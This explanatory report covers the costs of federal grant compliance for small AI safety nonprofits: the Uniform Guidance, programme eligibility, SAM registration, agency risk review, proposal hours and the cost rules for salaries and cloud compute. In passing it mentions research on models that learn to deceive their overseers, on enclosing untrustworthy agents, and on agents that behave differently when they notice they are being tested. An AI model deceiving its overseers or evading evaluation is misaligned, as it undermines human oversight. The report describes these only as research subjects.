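# Federal grant compliance and audit costs for small AI safety research groups

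## How federal research grants work and where small AI safety groups fit

A federal research grant is an agreement under which a US government agency pays an outside organisation to do work that serves a public purpose. Universities, state governments and nonprofits all receive such grants, most of them under a single set of rules called the Uniform Guidance. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes these rules as Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), OMB's latest revision affects more than $1.2 trillion in annual funding.

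AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, could use only a very small part of that sum. Nonprofits with a handful of staff, funded mostly by private donations, do much of this research. They can also apply for federal money. A group that wins an award becomes a recipient, the organisation that answers to the agency for how the money is spent. It also takes on compliance overhead, which is the staff time, fees and financial risk that arise because the money is federal.

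### Grants, contracts and gifts

According to the Environmental Protection Agency, Congress passed the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 because it worried that agencies were using grants to avoid the competition and purchasing rules that govern contracts. Under the act, the choice between a grant and a contract depends on the main purpose of the relationship. An agency must use a procurement contract when it is acquiring something "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government", according to the statutory text quoted in *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a comparison from the Department of Energy's OSTI. It uses a grant when it is supporting a public purpose authorised by law. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency also takes a substantial part in the work.

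If an agency wants a group to test a particular language model before its staff start using it, the agency is buying a service, so a contract fits. A grant fits if the same group proposes to study why models learn to deceive their overseers and to publish the findings. Much model-testing work could plausibly be funded either way, and the agency decides which to use.

The choice between a grant and a contract determines what the group owes. A contractor must deliver the goods or service, but a grant recipient faces no legal action for missing the objectives, according to the University of Florida's *Grants, Cooperative Agreements, and Contracts*. An alignment project can therefore end in a negative result without violating the agreement, which is a large part of why grants suit research. Because the agency has no product to inspect, it checks which costs the recipient charged, whether they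 belonged to the project, and whether records prove it. The main exception is the fixed amount award, where the agency pays for agreed results and does not routinely check actual costs.

A philanthropic gift can come with far fewer conditions than a federal grant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, lists a $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus, a small alignment research group, under the title "Operating Expenses". Money for that purpose can pay for a researcher, rent or an accountant, and nobody has to sort the bills by project. A private donor may well ask for a budget and a report, but can waive those conditions because the donor set them. A federal official distributes money that Congress appropriated, under rules that bind both the agency and the group, and is much less free to overlook a missing receipt.

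### Which rule prevails

The Congressional Research Service briefing *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a federal grant. The statute that authorises the programme comes first, followed by federal regulations, which include the Uniform Guidance and any regulations specific to the agency or programme. The agency's non-regulatory guidance and the terms of the individual award rank below these.

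Under the current text of the Uniform Guidance, eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards*, an agency's own regulation generally overrides the guidance where the two conflict. The audit chapter is an exception because it rests directly on the Single Audit Act. An agency's manual or handbook does not override the guidance unless a statute requires what the manual contains or OMB's rules on exceptions allow it. An agency can impose a requirement on a recipient only by going through public notice and comment or by writing it into the award's terms. A group that receives an unfamiliar demand can therefore reasonably ask which regulation or award term it comes from.

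Agencies may also make exceptions for a single award unless a law forbids it, but they cannot waive the audit chapter. Only the agency that oversees the recipient's indirect-cost rate can make exceptions that concern indirect costs, which are shared expenses, such as rent and accounting, that no single project causes.

It is more practical for a small group to read the rules from the bottom up, starting with the award document, which is the shortest and most specific and contains references to the others. Its terms can still surprise a newcomer, because an agency may incorporate whole bodies of rules with a one-line reference.

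### The Uniform Guidance

Before 2013, OMB set out its grant rules in separate numbered circulars. Nonprofits followed Circular A-122 for allowable costs, A-110 for administrative requirements and A-133 for audits, while universities and state governments had their own cost circulars. In December 2013 OMB published the Uniform Guidance, which replaced seven circulars and part of an eighth, and agencies put it into force a year later. OMB's *Guidance for Federal Financial Assistance* (2024) lists the aims of that first version as better programme results, less administrative burden, and less risk of fraud, waste and abuse. Reducing burden conflicts with reducing that risk, and every later revision has had to balance the two again.

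The text has six subparts:

- **A** defines the terms.
- **B** sets out whom the rules cover and how they rank against other law.
- **C** deals with everything before the award, including the agency's review of applicants.
- **D** governs the life of the award: payment, purchasing, reports, partners, records and closeout.
- **E** contains the cost principles, which decide what a recipient may charge.
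- **F** covers the single audit, the yearly audit of organisations that spend $1 million or more in federal awards.

Agencies must apply all six subparts to nonprofits. They may apply the first five to companies, but subpart F does not apply to for-profit organisations, so a safety group that incorporates as a company has somewhat different duties.

In 2020 OMB revised the guidance mainly to improve how agencies design programmes and measure what recipients achieve. The 2024 revision, which took effect that October, was also meant to align the guidance with newer statutes and the administration's priorities, reduce burden, clarify passages that agencies had read differently, and put the whole text in plain language. OMB received about 829 public comments on the draft. For small recipients, the most tangible changes were increases in two thresholds. OMB raised the level of federal spending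 that triggers a single audit from $750,000 to $1 million, and the price at which an item counts as equipment from $5,000 to $10,000. It also rewrote the template for funding announcements to try to remove unnecessary obstacles for applicants.

Through both revisions, OMB's Uniform Guidance has remained guidance addressed to agencies. It binds recipients because agencies adopt it in their own regulations and write it into awards. CRS counted at least 35 agencies that had adopted it. In May 2026, OMB proposed turning it into directly binding regulation, but Congress has blocked the plan until 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026).

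### The people a recipient deals with

The program officer is usually the first federal employee a research group meets, and the one who understands the research. Program officers run the funding program, follow the project and read its progress reports, but they usually cannot change the award. When the rules require prior approval, the recipient needs it in writing from an official with the authority to give it, who at most agencies is the grants officer. A program officer's email agreeing to move money between budget lines may therefore not count as approval.

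Grants officers handle the business side, and their demands begin before the award. Under the eCFR text, an agency must assess the risk each applicant poses. It should look at the applicant's financial stability, management systems, record on earlier federal awards, past audit reports and ability to follow the rules. A first-time applicant has no federal record and may have no audit either. The agency can respond by attaching specific conditions to the award, such as paying only after the group has spent its own money, asking for more detailed financial reports, requiring extra approvals, or telling the group to get management help. It has to give its reasons, explain how the group can get the conditions removed, and lift them promptly once the group has met them. The test doesn't mention size, but it favours organisations that have held federal money before, and few small AI safety groups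 have.

A group deals with a third office only if it wants an indirect-cost rate based on its own accounts. One federal agency, called the cognizant agency for indirect costs, reviews the group's figures and negotiates the rate on behalf of the whole government. It can require a full proposal with supporting accounts.

Most auditors come from outside the government. For a single audit, the recipient hires a public accountant who meets the government's auditing standards; a nonprofit's internal auditor does not qualify. The auditor can ask for evidence behind any charge and may report a questioned cost if the charge breaks the rules, looks unreasonable or lacks adequate documents. If a group cannot connect a cloud-computing invoice to the funded project, the auditor can question the full amount, even if the group acted honestly and ran the experiment.

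An agency's inspector general, who heads its independent office for audits and investigations, may see any record that bears on the award and interview the recipient's staff, regardless of how much the recipient spends. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, may do the same. A recipient must normally keep its records for three years after its final financial report, and the right of access continues for as long as it keeps them. A recipient with credible evidence of fraud, bribery or certain related offences in connection with the award must promptly report it in writing to both the agency and its inspector general.

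The awarding agency, not an auditor or inspector general, decides whether to take the money back. It can disallow a cost, withhold payments or, in serious cases, begin proceedings to bar the organisation from federal awards.

### The small AI safety group

Most organisations that work on technical AI safety are very small, often five people or fewer, and even the well-known ones are small by the standards of federal recipients. Tax filings give a fair picture of three of them. METR tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, Redwood Research works on ways to control models that may be untrustworthy, and Palisade Research, with a staff of about six, studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. The figures below come from summaries of their 2024 filings in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*, and Impala's *Palisade Research*.

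| Organisation | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | $5.4 million |
| Redwood Research | $22,000 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |
| Palisade Research | $3.2 million | $1.5 million | $2.3 million |

All three are tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, the usual legal form in the field. Some groups first operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that legally receives and manages money for a project. FAR.AI, a larger safety organisation, spent most of 2022 as a sponsored project of Players Philanthropy Fund before incorporating that October, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. Such a group may have done several years of good research but have only a year or two of accounts in its own name. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equalled its surplus for the year, which suggests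 that 2024 was its first year of separate accounts.

Income can vary widely from year to year. Redwood took in $13.9 million in 2021 and spent $2.3 million. In 2024 it took in almost nothing and drew on reserves, which would have lasted a little over two more years at that year's rate of spending. Palisade received seven grants in 2024 from funders including Founders Pledge, the Good Forever Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. The median grant was $150,000 and the largest was about $726,000. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of METR's revenue, but that line on the tax form would include government grants as well as private ones, so the percentage alone does not show that the money was private. At the top of the range, FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival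 and Flourishing Fund, and that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It named no federal agency among its principal supporters.

These groups have few finance staff. METR's 2024 filing lists two people who held the title of treasurer during the year, one of them also chief operating officer and the other also secretary. Redwood paid a chief financial officer in 2023, when it spent $12.6 million, but lists the same person in 2024 as an unpaid secretary and treasurer. Nobody in either 2024 list has a title that covers finance alone or mentions federal grants. The lists cover only officers and the best-paid employees, however, so they would not include a bookkeeper or an outside accounting firm.

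A hypothetical alignment nonprofit has six employees. Five do research, and the sixth handles payroll, contracts, the lease and donor reports. An outside bookkeeper closes the accounts each month. The group has its own 501(c)(3) status and a few private funders, but it has never held a federal award, negotiated an indirect-cost rate or gone through a single audit. It now has the chance to receive a one-year federal award with $900,000 in direct costs, meaning costs it can tie to the project. That would be the largest sum it has received from any source, and the overhead it charges on top could push the total past the $1 million audit threshold.

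A large university that wins the same award already has a grants office, a negotiated rate and a yearly single audit, so one more award adds little to its costs. The six-person group has to build or buy most of what it needs for a single award, and the work falls to researchers or to an operations manager who is already fully occupied. If that difference is large enough, compliance overhead pushes public money toward organisations that already have compliance offices, whatever the merit of the research. A small group's absence from the list of winners would not prove this, since the group may have found no programme that fits its work, lost on the merits, or never applied because a private funder offered similar money on easier terms. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much money and staff time compliance takes at each step, starting with finding a programme that will accept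 the group.

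## Finding a programme that accepts the group, and applying to it

Eligibility rules can exclude a small nonprofit before it spends anything on compliance. Each funding announcement lists the kinds of organisation that may apply. Two recent federal programmes covered subjects that small AI safety groups work on, but only one was open to such groups.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is a joint programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across most of the sciences. The agencies began recruiting universities for it in 2026. DARPA lists three research areas: interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model to what its operators intend), and adversarial robustness (making a model withstand deliberate attack).

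Small safety groups already work on many of these problems. One challenge in DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for research teams, is to build secure enclosures for AI agents that may not be trustworthy, which is close to Redwood Research's main subject. Another is to design tests that still predict real behaviour when a capable agent realises it is being tested. This matters to anyone who evaluates advanced models, as METR does.

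Neither organisation can lead a project, because only US universities and military academies may apply, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public website. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot take part in any role. Each university may submit one abstract per round, on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. If a university sends several, reviewers evaluate only the first that meets the requirements. In the first round a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including overhead, and run for 12 months. By August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions.

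The hypothetical six-person nonprofit's project, with $900,000 in direct costs over one year, would suit the programme in subject, length and probably cost. But the group could join only as a partner on a university's team, for example as a subawardee or consultant, and only with the approval of Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme. Riverside pays the universities through subcontracts, so the money would pass through Riverside and then the university before reaching the group. Each university can submit only one abstract, so the group would also have to persuade a university to use it on a shared project while the university's own faculty compete to use it for theirs. The organisers expect a new round about every six months, and a university can revise an unsuccessful idea and try again.

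Universities have staff to handle this kind of competition. Before the first round, DARPA asked universities to describe their capabilities and received nearly 130 responses. In *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the University of Colorado Boulder's research office asked people across the campus about their expertise, infrastructure and past work so that it could write a single reply for the university. In a six-person group, the researchers or the operations manager would have to do that work.

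### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

An earlier NSF programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), accepted applications from universities and non-academic nonprofits on the same terms. It called for research on machine-learning systems whose designers can give strong evidence of safety. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years, offering up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones, which had to include experiments on an actual system. The philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it.

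NSF later announced 11 awards totalling $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. Six of the projects involved more than one institution. The recipients NSF named were all universities, apart from a research institute attached to Augusta University, and none was an independent nonprofit.

The announcement doesn't give the number of nonprofit applicants, so we can't tell from it whether nonprofits applied and lost or didn't apply. The subject may have put some of them off. NSF wanted applicants to state a precise safety property for a whole system and then show that the system had it, and it excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. Several winners planned to work on self-driving vehicles, robots or power grids, which are fairly different from the general-purpose models that METR and Redwood study. Such groups were formally eligible, so ineligibility doesn't explain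 their absence from the list of winners, but the list alone is little evidence of whether compliance overhead does. NSF has since archived the call, so a group can't apply to it today.

### NSF's general rules on who may apply

A group that finds no programme for AI safety can still consider NSF's ordinary research funding. *Chapter I* of NSF's proposal guide lists nonprofits outside academia as eligible if they are in the United States and directly associated with research or education. NSF's examples include museums, observatories and independent research laboratories, and an alignment nonprofit with its own research staff plausibly counts as an independent research laboratory. NSF is more selective with companies, but it may fund an unsolicited proposal from one when, for example, the project is of special national concern or unusually good.

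NSF does not directly fund individuals who have no affiliation with an organisation, except through its postdoctoral fellowships. It says this is because recipients must be able to show that they can comply fully with the Uniform Guidance, and it urges individuals to join an organisation that can. An independent alignment researcher therefore needs an employer, or possibly a fiscal sponsor, before NSF will consider a proposal.

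NSF publishes broad "program descriptions" that use the general eligibility rules, and many of its programmes accept proposals at any time. It also publishes narrower "solicitations", which can exclude whole categories of applicant, limit the number of proposals per organisation or cap overhead. A nonprofit should therefore read a solicitation's eligibility paragraph first.

A small group may do better to start with a smaller request. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the ceilings on several types of short award. Including overhead, a grant for exploratory, early-stage work can now reach $400,000 over two years, and a planning grant $200,000 a year for up to two years. Neither would pay for the whole $900,000 project, but either could fund a first piece of it and give the group a federal record. On its own, an award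 of that size would also leave the group far below the single-audit threshold.

The easiest way to test whether a project fits is to send NSF a concept outline, generally no more than two pages long, before writing a full proposal. Some types of proposal require an outline, and for those NSF returns or refuses the full proposal if the applicant has not first obtained a program officer's written agreement. Anyone else may send one voluntarily and get informal feedback. A group that gets a discouraging reply has lost perhaps a day or two of work, compared with several weeks for a rejected proposal. A group that finds nothing suitable might still get funding through a subaward from a university or through NSF's X-Labs programme for independent research teams.

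### Registration

Once the group has found a programme, it has to register in the System for Award Management, or SAM.gov, the government's main database of organisations that seek or hold federal awards. It receives a Unique Entity Identifier there, which every NSF proposal must include. The registration becomes active only after SAM staff validate the organisation and the Internal Revenue Service then validates its details. NSF blocks submission until the registration is active and cannot override SAM's records. A group that starts registering in the week of a deadline may therefore miss it.

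The organisation also certifies in SAM.gov that it complies with government-wide conditions for financial assistance. Someone with authority to bind the group has to read those conditions, and for a newcomer the certification may be the first legal commitment in the process. The group must then set up accounts in Research.gov, NSF's submission system, or use the government-wide portal Grants.gov. It also has to name an authorised representative who can sign and submit for it.

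The group must renew its SAM registration every year and keep it active while it has a proposal under review or an award in progress. If the registration lapses, NSF cannot approve an award or make payments, and reactivation takes longer than an ordinary renewal. In a six-person group, one operations manager probably handles the registration, so a reminder missed while that person is on leave could delay money for salaries. An organisation that will only ever be a subawardee can get an identifier without the full registration.

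### Written policies and accounts

NSF asks more of newcomers than of established recipients. According to NSF's *Chapter II*, an organisation that is new to NSF, or has had no active award in the previous five years, should be ready to submit basic information about itself. Much of the work is completing NSF's *Financial Management Systems Questionnaire* (2021), in which the applicant describes its accounts, controls and written procedures.

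For the hypothetical nonprofit, answering "yes" throughout would mean having at least these things in place:

- a written policy for deciding whether a cost is allowable, reasonable and connected to the award
- written accounting procedures that all employees have received
- written procedures for drawing federal cash only shortly before spending it
- a separate account code for each grant, so that the bookkeeper can print a list of that grant's costs
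- a way to compare spending with the approved budget, category by category
- a procedure for recording and certifying staff time
- a plan for checking subawardees, if the budget includes any

A competent bookkeeper can set up the account codes in ordinary accounting software, but separating duties is harder. NSF asks whether any one employee has complete control of both the accounting transactions and the daily running of federal projects. It also asks about the separation of duties in posting and approving accounting entries, requesting cash, approving purchases and reviewing reports. In the hypothetical group, the outside bookkeeper could post the entries and the operations manager could prepare purchases and cash requests. One of the five researchers would then have to approve them, and would need to learn the rules well enough to check what they were approving.

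Time records also affect the researchers. The questionnaire covers whether records account for all of an employee's working time, on both federal and private projects, and whether a supervisor signs them. NSF's *Information for First-Time Awardees* limits the requirement to employees who work on federally funded projects and lets the organisation choose a reasonable interval for certifying the records. In a group where all five researchers might contribute to the award, that limit may exempt only the operations manager.

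A new applicant has some choice about when to do this work. Under the eCFR text of the Uniform Guidance, agencies should consider whether applicants have to meet an administrative requirement when they apply or only when they receive an award. A group could therefore register first, submit a proposal, and write most of its policies once NSF showed serious interest. This would usually save work, because about four in five proposals fail. But the group might then rush its policies and delay its award, or describe controls it does not have. The person who signs the questionnaire certifies that the answers are true, and a deliberately false answer is a criminal offence.

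The form itself has fallen slightly behind the rules. It dates from December 2021 and still uses the old single-audit threshold of $750,000.

### The proposal

NSF expects a full proposal to describe the project's objectives, significance and methods, the qualifications of the people and the organisation, and the money requested. Reviewers judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. For the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, for example, applicants had 15 pages for the project description, which needed four sections under prescribed headings. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. Applicants also had to attach a data management plan and a numbered list of everyone involved, including unpaid collaborators.

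Applying is not difficult, but a newcomer can easily get a detail wrong. NSF will not accept a proposal after 5 p.m. local time on the deadline date, except in special circumstances such as a natural disaster. It also returns a proposal that duplicates, or nearly duplicates, one already under review in another of its programmes. A group therefore cannot improve its odds by sending the same text to several programmes at once, but it may ask NSF to consider a single proposal in more than one programme.

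Since December 2025, NSF has required recipients to share all the data behind a publication when it appears, and applicants must justify any exception in their data plan. An AI safety group that tests whether models can help with cyberattacks may have good reasons to withhold its prompts and results, but it has to explain those reasons to reviewers before the work begins, when it may not yet know which results will be dangerous.

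Applicants can also expect new instructions, because NSF intends to replace its whole proposal guide with a reorganised one in the early to middle part of fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026 (NSF, 2026). A small nonprofit that submits perhaps one proposal a year will have to do as much reading as a university research office that serves hundreds of applicants.

NSF tells applicants to allow up to six months for the scientific review. Its grants office then usually makes the award within 30 days of a favourable recommendation, but it may take longer if the organisation has had no NSF award in the previous five years. A first-time applicant should therefore plan for at least seven months between the deadline and receiving any money. If it can't keep the research team employed for that long, the people named in the proposal may have left before the award arrives.

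Starting early does not remove this problem. Under the eCFR text, a research recipient may normally charge the award for costs incurred in the 90 days before the award date, but at its own risk. Spending its $900,000 evenly over the year, the hypothetical group would spend about $222,000 in those 90 days, and the agency would owe none of it if the award fell through.

### The agency's review of a new applicant

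Besides approving the science, the agency must check the organisation before it makes an award. For an award as large as the hypothetical one, §200.206 of the Uniform Guidance requires officials to consult the responsibility and qualification records in SAM.gov, along with the government's "Do Not Pay" databases. They then assess risk, and may consider the applicant's record, the size of the award, and the risks of fraud or cyberattack. The agency must describe its risk criteria in the funding announcement, so a group can check itself against them before it applies.

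NSF's version of the financial test could be awkward for organisations that depend on donations, because it checks whether the applicant could sustain normal operations without NSF's money. NSF asks for audited financial statements from the previous two years, among other records, and looks in particular at how assets compare with liabilities. According to the questionnaire, an applicant without audited statements may send unaudited ones with its tax returns. This matters for a young group, which may not have existed for two years and would have to pay for an ordinary audit of its accounts.

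An official who looked only at Redwood Research's near-zero revenue in 2024 might think it was in trouble, although its reserves suggest that it was secure. NSF considers assets and liabilities, which would help Redwood, but it also lists "limited revenue streams" as a possible warning sign, and many safety groups depend on a few large donors. The hypothetical nonprofit would be in a weaker position. The award would be the largest sum it had ever received, so it would have to show that it could survive without the money.

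An agency with doubts can still make the award and attach specific conditions under §200.208. It can require extra reports or approvals, pay only by reimbursement, monitor the project more closely, or withhold permission to start the next phase until the recipient shows acceptable performance. Reimbursement would be the most serious condition for the hypothetical group. The group would spend about $75,000 a month on direct costs, so a two-month gap between paying its staff and receiving federal cash would tie up about $150,000 of private money.

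Before imposing a condition, the agency must notify the recipient and explain how long it has to correct the problem and how it can ask for reconsideration. The agency can revise its risk assessment at any time during the award, which could mean easier terms for a group that performs well or stricter ones for a group that reports late.

Failing the review does not always go on an applicant's record. An agency enters a refusal in SAM.gov, where it stays for five years, only if it refused solely because of the applicant's record on earlier federal awards or its record of integrity and business ethics. A refusal would not be entered if an honest first-time applicant was turned down because its finances were too weak, and the applicant can build up its reserves and try again.

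### Hours per proposal and per award

The main cost of applying is staff time. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice required by federal paperwork law, NSF estimated that each proposal takes an average of 120 hours. It expected 43,000 proposals a year, for a total of 5.16 million hours.

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) reports higher figures, from a survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who had applied for federal research money between 2009 and 2012. The average proposal took 171 hours, 116 from the lead investigator and 55 from the co-investigators. Time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won, although people who submitted more proposals received more funding. Hill, in *How long does it take to write a research grant application*, thought the total rather high, but was judging from somewhat dated personal experience.

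A group spends time on its losing proposals as well as the winning one, so if each proposal takes *h* hours and has a probability *p* of success, the expected time per award is *h* divided by *p*. NSF makes about 8,300 awards a year from 43,000 proposals, a success rate of roughly 19 per cent. The rate was higher recently. In its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)*, NSF expected to make 12,900 awards from 46,500 proposals in fiscal 2024, or about 28 per cent.

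| Estimate of hours | Success rate used | Hours per proposal | Expected hours per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 27.7% (expected for fiscal 2024) | 120 | 433 |
| NSF | 19.3% (2026) | 120 | 622 |
| von Hippel and von Hippel | 19.3% (2026) | 171 | 886 |

The fall in the success rate alone raised the expected time per award by more than 40 per cent, based on NSF's estimate of hours. At the 2026 rate, one award takes an expected 622 to 886 hours, or about 6 to 9 per cent of the hours the hypothetical group's five researchers work in a year. If an hour of their time costs $100 in pay and benefits, the total is $62,000 to $89,000, or 7 to 10 per cent of the $900,000 project.

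These figures are rough for a small AI safety group. The success rate covers all fields and types of applicant, and a nonprofit with no federal record may do worse. The survey counted investigators' hours, so it would miss the work of a university's grants office, which a small group has to do itself. Registration and policy-writing take additional time, but the group does most of that work once and can reuse it in later applications. The survey also predates AI models that can draft routine sections in minutes, so the writing may now go faster. Some of the hours shouldn't be counted as compliance overhead, because private funders also expect a written case for the research.

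By this arithmetic, applying can still be worthwhile, since a single proposal would cost the group $12,000 to $17,000 in staff time for a 19 per cent chance at $900,000 of research funding. The greater difficulty is that the group may have to apply several times. Von Hippel and von Hippel considered how many years researchers can keep applying without success, and concluded that funding rates below about 20 per cent would probably drive at least half of active researchers away from federal funding. NSF's current rate is just under that level. If each attempt had an independent 19 per cent chance, three attempts would all fail slightly more than half the time. Each review can take up to six months, so three in a row could take a year and a half, and a nonprofit with a year of reserves might not last that long.

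## Budgeting direct costs under the federal cost principles

A proposal to NSF includes a budget for each year of support and a justification of up to five pages. The federal cost principles apply to that budget and to every charge the group makes after winning the award.

The hypothetical nonprofit asks for $900,000 in direct costs to study why language models learn to deceive their overseers. It budgets $600,000 for salaries and benefits, $150,000 for cloud compute, $20,000 for travel, $60,000 for a server and $70,000 for a subaward to another organisation that will carry out part of the project. The same five researchers also work on a philanthropic grant to build interpretability tools, so the group has to keep the two projects' costs separate.

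### Reasonable, allocable and allowable

A cost is reasonable under §200.404 if it is no more than a prudent person would have paid in the circumstances at the time. Relevant factors include market prices, arm's-length bargaining and the group's own written policies. It is reasonable for a group to compare several cloud providers and rent processors at the going rate, but not to pay twice that rate to a company owned by a board member. The cost of an experiment that finds nothing can still be reasonable, because the test applies to the decision to spend, not the result.

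A cost is allocable under §200.405 to the extent that the award benefits from it. The group can charge the award for training a deceptive model that the funded experiments need, but not for testing a model on behalf of its philanthropic funder, even if the price is reasonable.

Under §200.403, an allowable cost must be reasonable and allocable, and no rule or award term may exclude it. The group must also apply the same policies to federal and private money, document the cost adequately, and normally incur it within the approved budget period. The fee for publishing a paper on the funded experiments is allowable, although OMB's 2026 proposed rule would limit such charges. A researcher's salary for an afternoon spent urging a state senator to support an AI safety bill is unallowable, even if the bill is about deceptive models and the salary is modest.

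The group must refund any disallowed charge with interest. If it is unsure whether a cost is allowable, §200.407 lets it ask the agency for written approval before spending the money. Approval is optional for most costs, but a small group with no grants lawyer may find it cheaper to email the grants officer first than to dispute a disallowed charge two years later.

### Salaries and the limits on them

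At about $100 an hour, each researcher costs the group $200,000 a year, of which perhaps $160,000 is salary and the rest benefits. The $600,000 line therefore pays for 60 per cent of the five researchers' time. It doesn't include the operations manager, because recipients should normally treat administrative salaries as indirect costs and recover them through overhead. A recipient can charge these salaries directly only if the work is integral to the award, the person is specifically identified with it, and overhead doesn't already cover the salary. NSF also requires them to be included in the approved budget or approved in writing.

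AI safety groups compete with AI companies for researchers, so their salaries can look high to a federal official. Under the current §200.430 (eCFR, *Compensation—personal services*), pay is reasonable to the extent that it is consistent with what the organisation pays for similar work in its other activities. If it has no similar work, pay is compared with rates in the labour market where it recruits. A group that already pays $160,000 from donations has a good case for charging the same rate to a grant. A large pay rise when federal money arrives would attract special scrutiny.

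The lead researcher in a small nonprofit is often also its director. The group must determine that an officer's pay is reasonable for the services actually performed and is not a way of distributing surplus funds. Board minutes comparing the salary with those at similar organisations would help show this. Benefits also need written policies. Paid leave, for example, can be charged only under an established written leave policy, so an informal understanding that people take what they need isn't enough.

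NSF's own salary policy could be a more serious obstacle. NSF generally limits the salary in a proposal budget to two months a year for each "senior/key" person, across all of that person's NSF grants. It reasons that research is part of a professor's normal job, which the university already pays for. NSF applies the same general principles to non-academic organisations, although an independent nonprofit has no teaching budget to cover the other ten months.

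If all five researchers counted as senior/key, the group would be asking for 7.2 months (60 per cent of a year) for each, or 36 person-months in total. Only ten of those, worth about $167,000, would fall within the limit. The remaining $433,000 would depend on an exception, which the group must disclose and justify in its budget and which NSF must specifically approve in the award. If only the lead researcher were senior/key and the others were "other professionals", the amount needing an exception would fall to about $87,000. Nothing in the policy suggests that NSF routinely refuses such requests, but the group should ask a program officer about it before writing the rest of the proposal.

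After the award, the group can raise someone's months above the limit without asking for approval, as long as the project's objectives and scope stay the same. The amount of the award does not increase.

Other agencies have different limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, applies a salary cap set by Congress. According to NIH's *Guidance on Salary Limitation for Grants and Cooperative Agreements FY 2026* (2026), the cap is a salary rate of $228,000 a year, and it covers executive salaries within overhead as well as salaries charged directly. Harvard University's *Correction to Guidance on Salary Limitation for Grants and Cooperative Agreements FY2026* (2026) records that NIH later moved the effective date from 11 January to 1 January. The salaries in the example are below the cap, but if a researcher earned $300,000 and spent 60 per cent of the year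 on an NIH project, the group could charge only $136,800 to the grant and would have to pay the other $43,200 from other funds.

### Splitting one researcher's week

The records behind a salary charge must cover all of an employee's paid time, accurately reflect the work, and support how the salary is divided between projects. The eCFR text allows these records to use percentages, so a salaried researcher doesn't necessarily have to log every hour. Employees legally entitled to overtime do need a record of their total hours worked each day.

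Suppose that in a 40-hour week a researcher spends 20 hours on the deception project, 12 on the interpretability tools and two on an appeal to donors. The other six go on a team meeting and on fixing code that both projects use. The first 34 hours are easy to assign, but the last six could reasonably go several ways:

| Treatment of the six shared hours | Share of the week charged to the federal award |
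|---|---|
| Split equally between the projects | 57.5% |
| Split in proportion to the 20 and 12 project hours | 59.4% |
| Charged entirely to the federal award | 65.0% |

Charging all six hours to the federal award would fail the allocability test because the private project also benefits. Either of the other methods could be defensible. §200.405 requires a group to split a cost by benefit if it can work out the proportions without undue effort, but allows any reasonable, documented basis if the work is too interrelated for that. The five researchers together cost $1 million a year, so if every week looked like this one, the choice between those two methods would shift almost $19,000 a year between the projects. The group should choose a method before it knows which project will run short of money, and then keep to it.

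The approved budget can't serve as the time record. The group may charge 60 per cent each month as an interim estimate, but it must later compare the estimate with the work people did and correct any difference. It can ignore a fluctuation of a month or two if the split is reasonable over a longer period. If one researcher spent only 40 per cent of their time on the award for a whole quarter because of a deadline on the private project, and didn't make up the difference later in the year, the group would have overcharged the award by $10,000.

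Because teaching, research and administration are hard to separate in an academic setting, the rules do not require universities to assess their shares precisely. A nonprofit's researchers may find their projects just as hard to separate, but this exception doesn't cover them. The practical difference may be small, because the nonprofit can also use percentages and reasonable approximations. If its records fall short of the standard, though, the government may require personnel activity reports, which would mean more paperwork for the researchers.

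### Cloud compute and model access

eCFR's text lists cloud servers among allowable costs, with an exception for prohibited telecommunications equipment and services. It has no separate entry for paid access to a commercial language model, but a metered bill for the project's own queries should qualify as a direct cost on ordinary principles. A flat subscription to a coding assistant that the whole staff uses is more like office software, and the group would have to split it or treat it as overhead.

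NSF accepts a request for computer services only if the organisation's policy is to charge them directly. The six-person group should therefore write that policy before it applies, and follow it on private grants too. It also needs to show how it reached $150,000. It might budget $100,000 for 40,000 hours of processor time at $2.50 an hour and $50,000 for queries to commercial models, and link both to a list of planned experiments. It can't add a margin for unforeseen risks, even though a new model can change which experiments are worth running.

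Cloud companies often offer researchers discounts, and the group must charge the award the net price. With a 20 per cent discount on a $10,000 bill, the group can charge $8,000. It can't charge the value of computing time that a company donates. A bookkeeper who works from list prices on a usage dashboard could easily overcharge the award by mistake.

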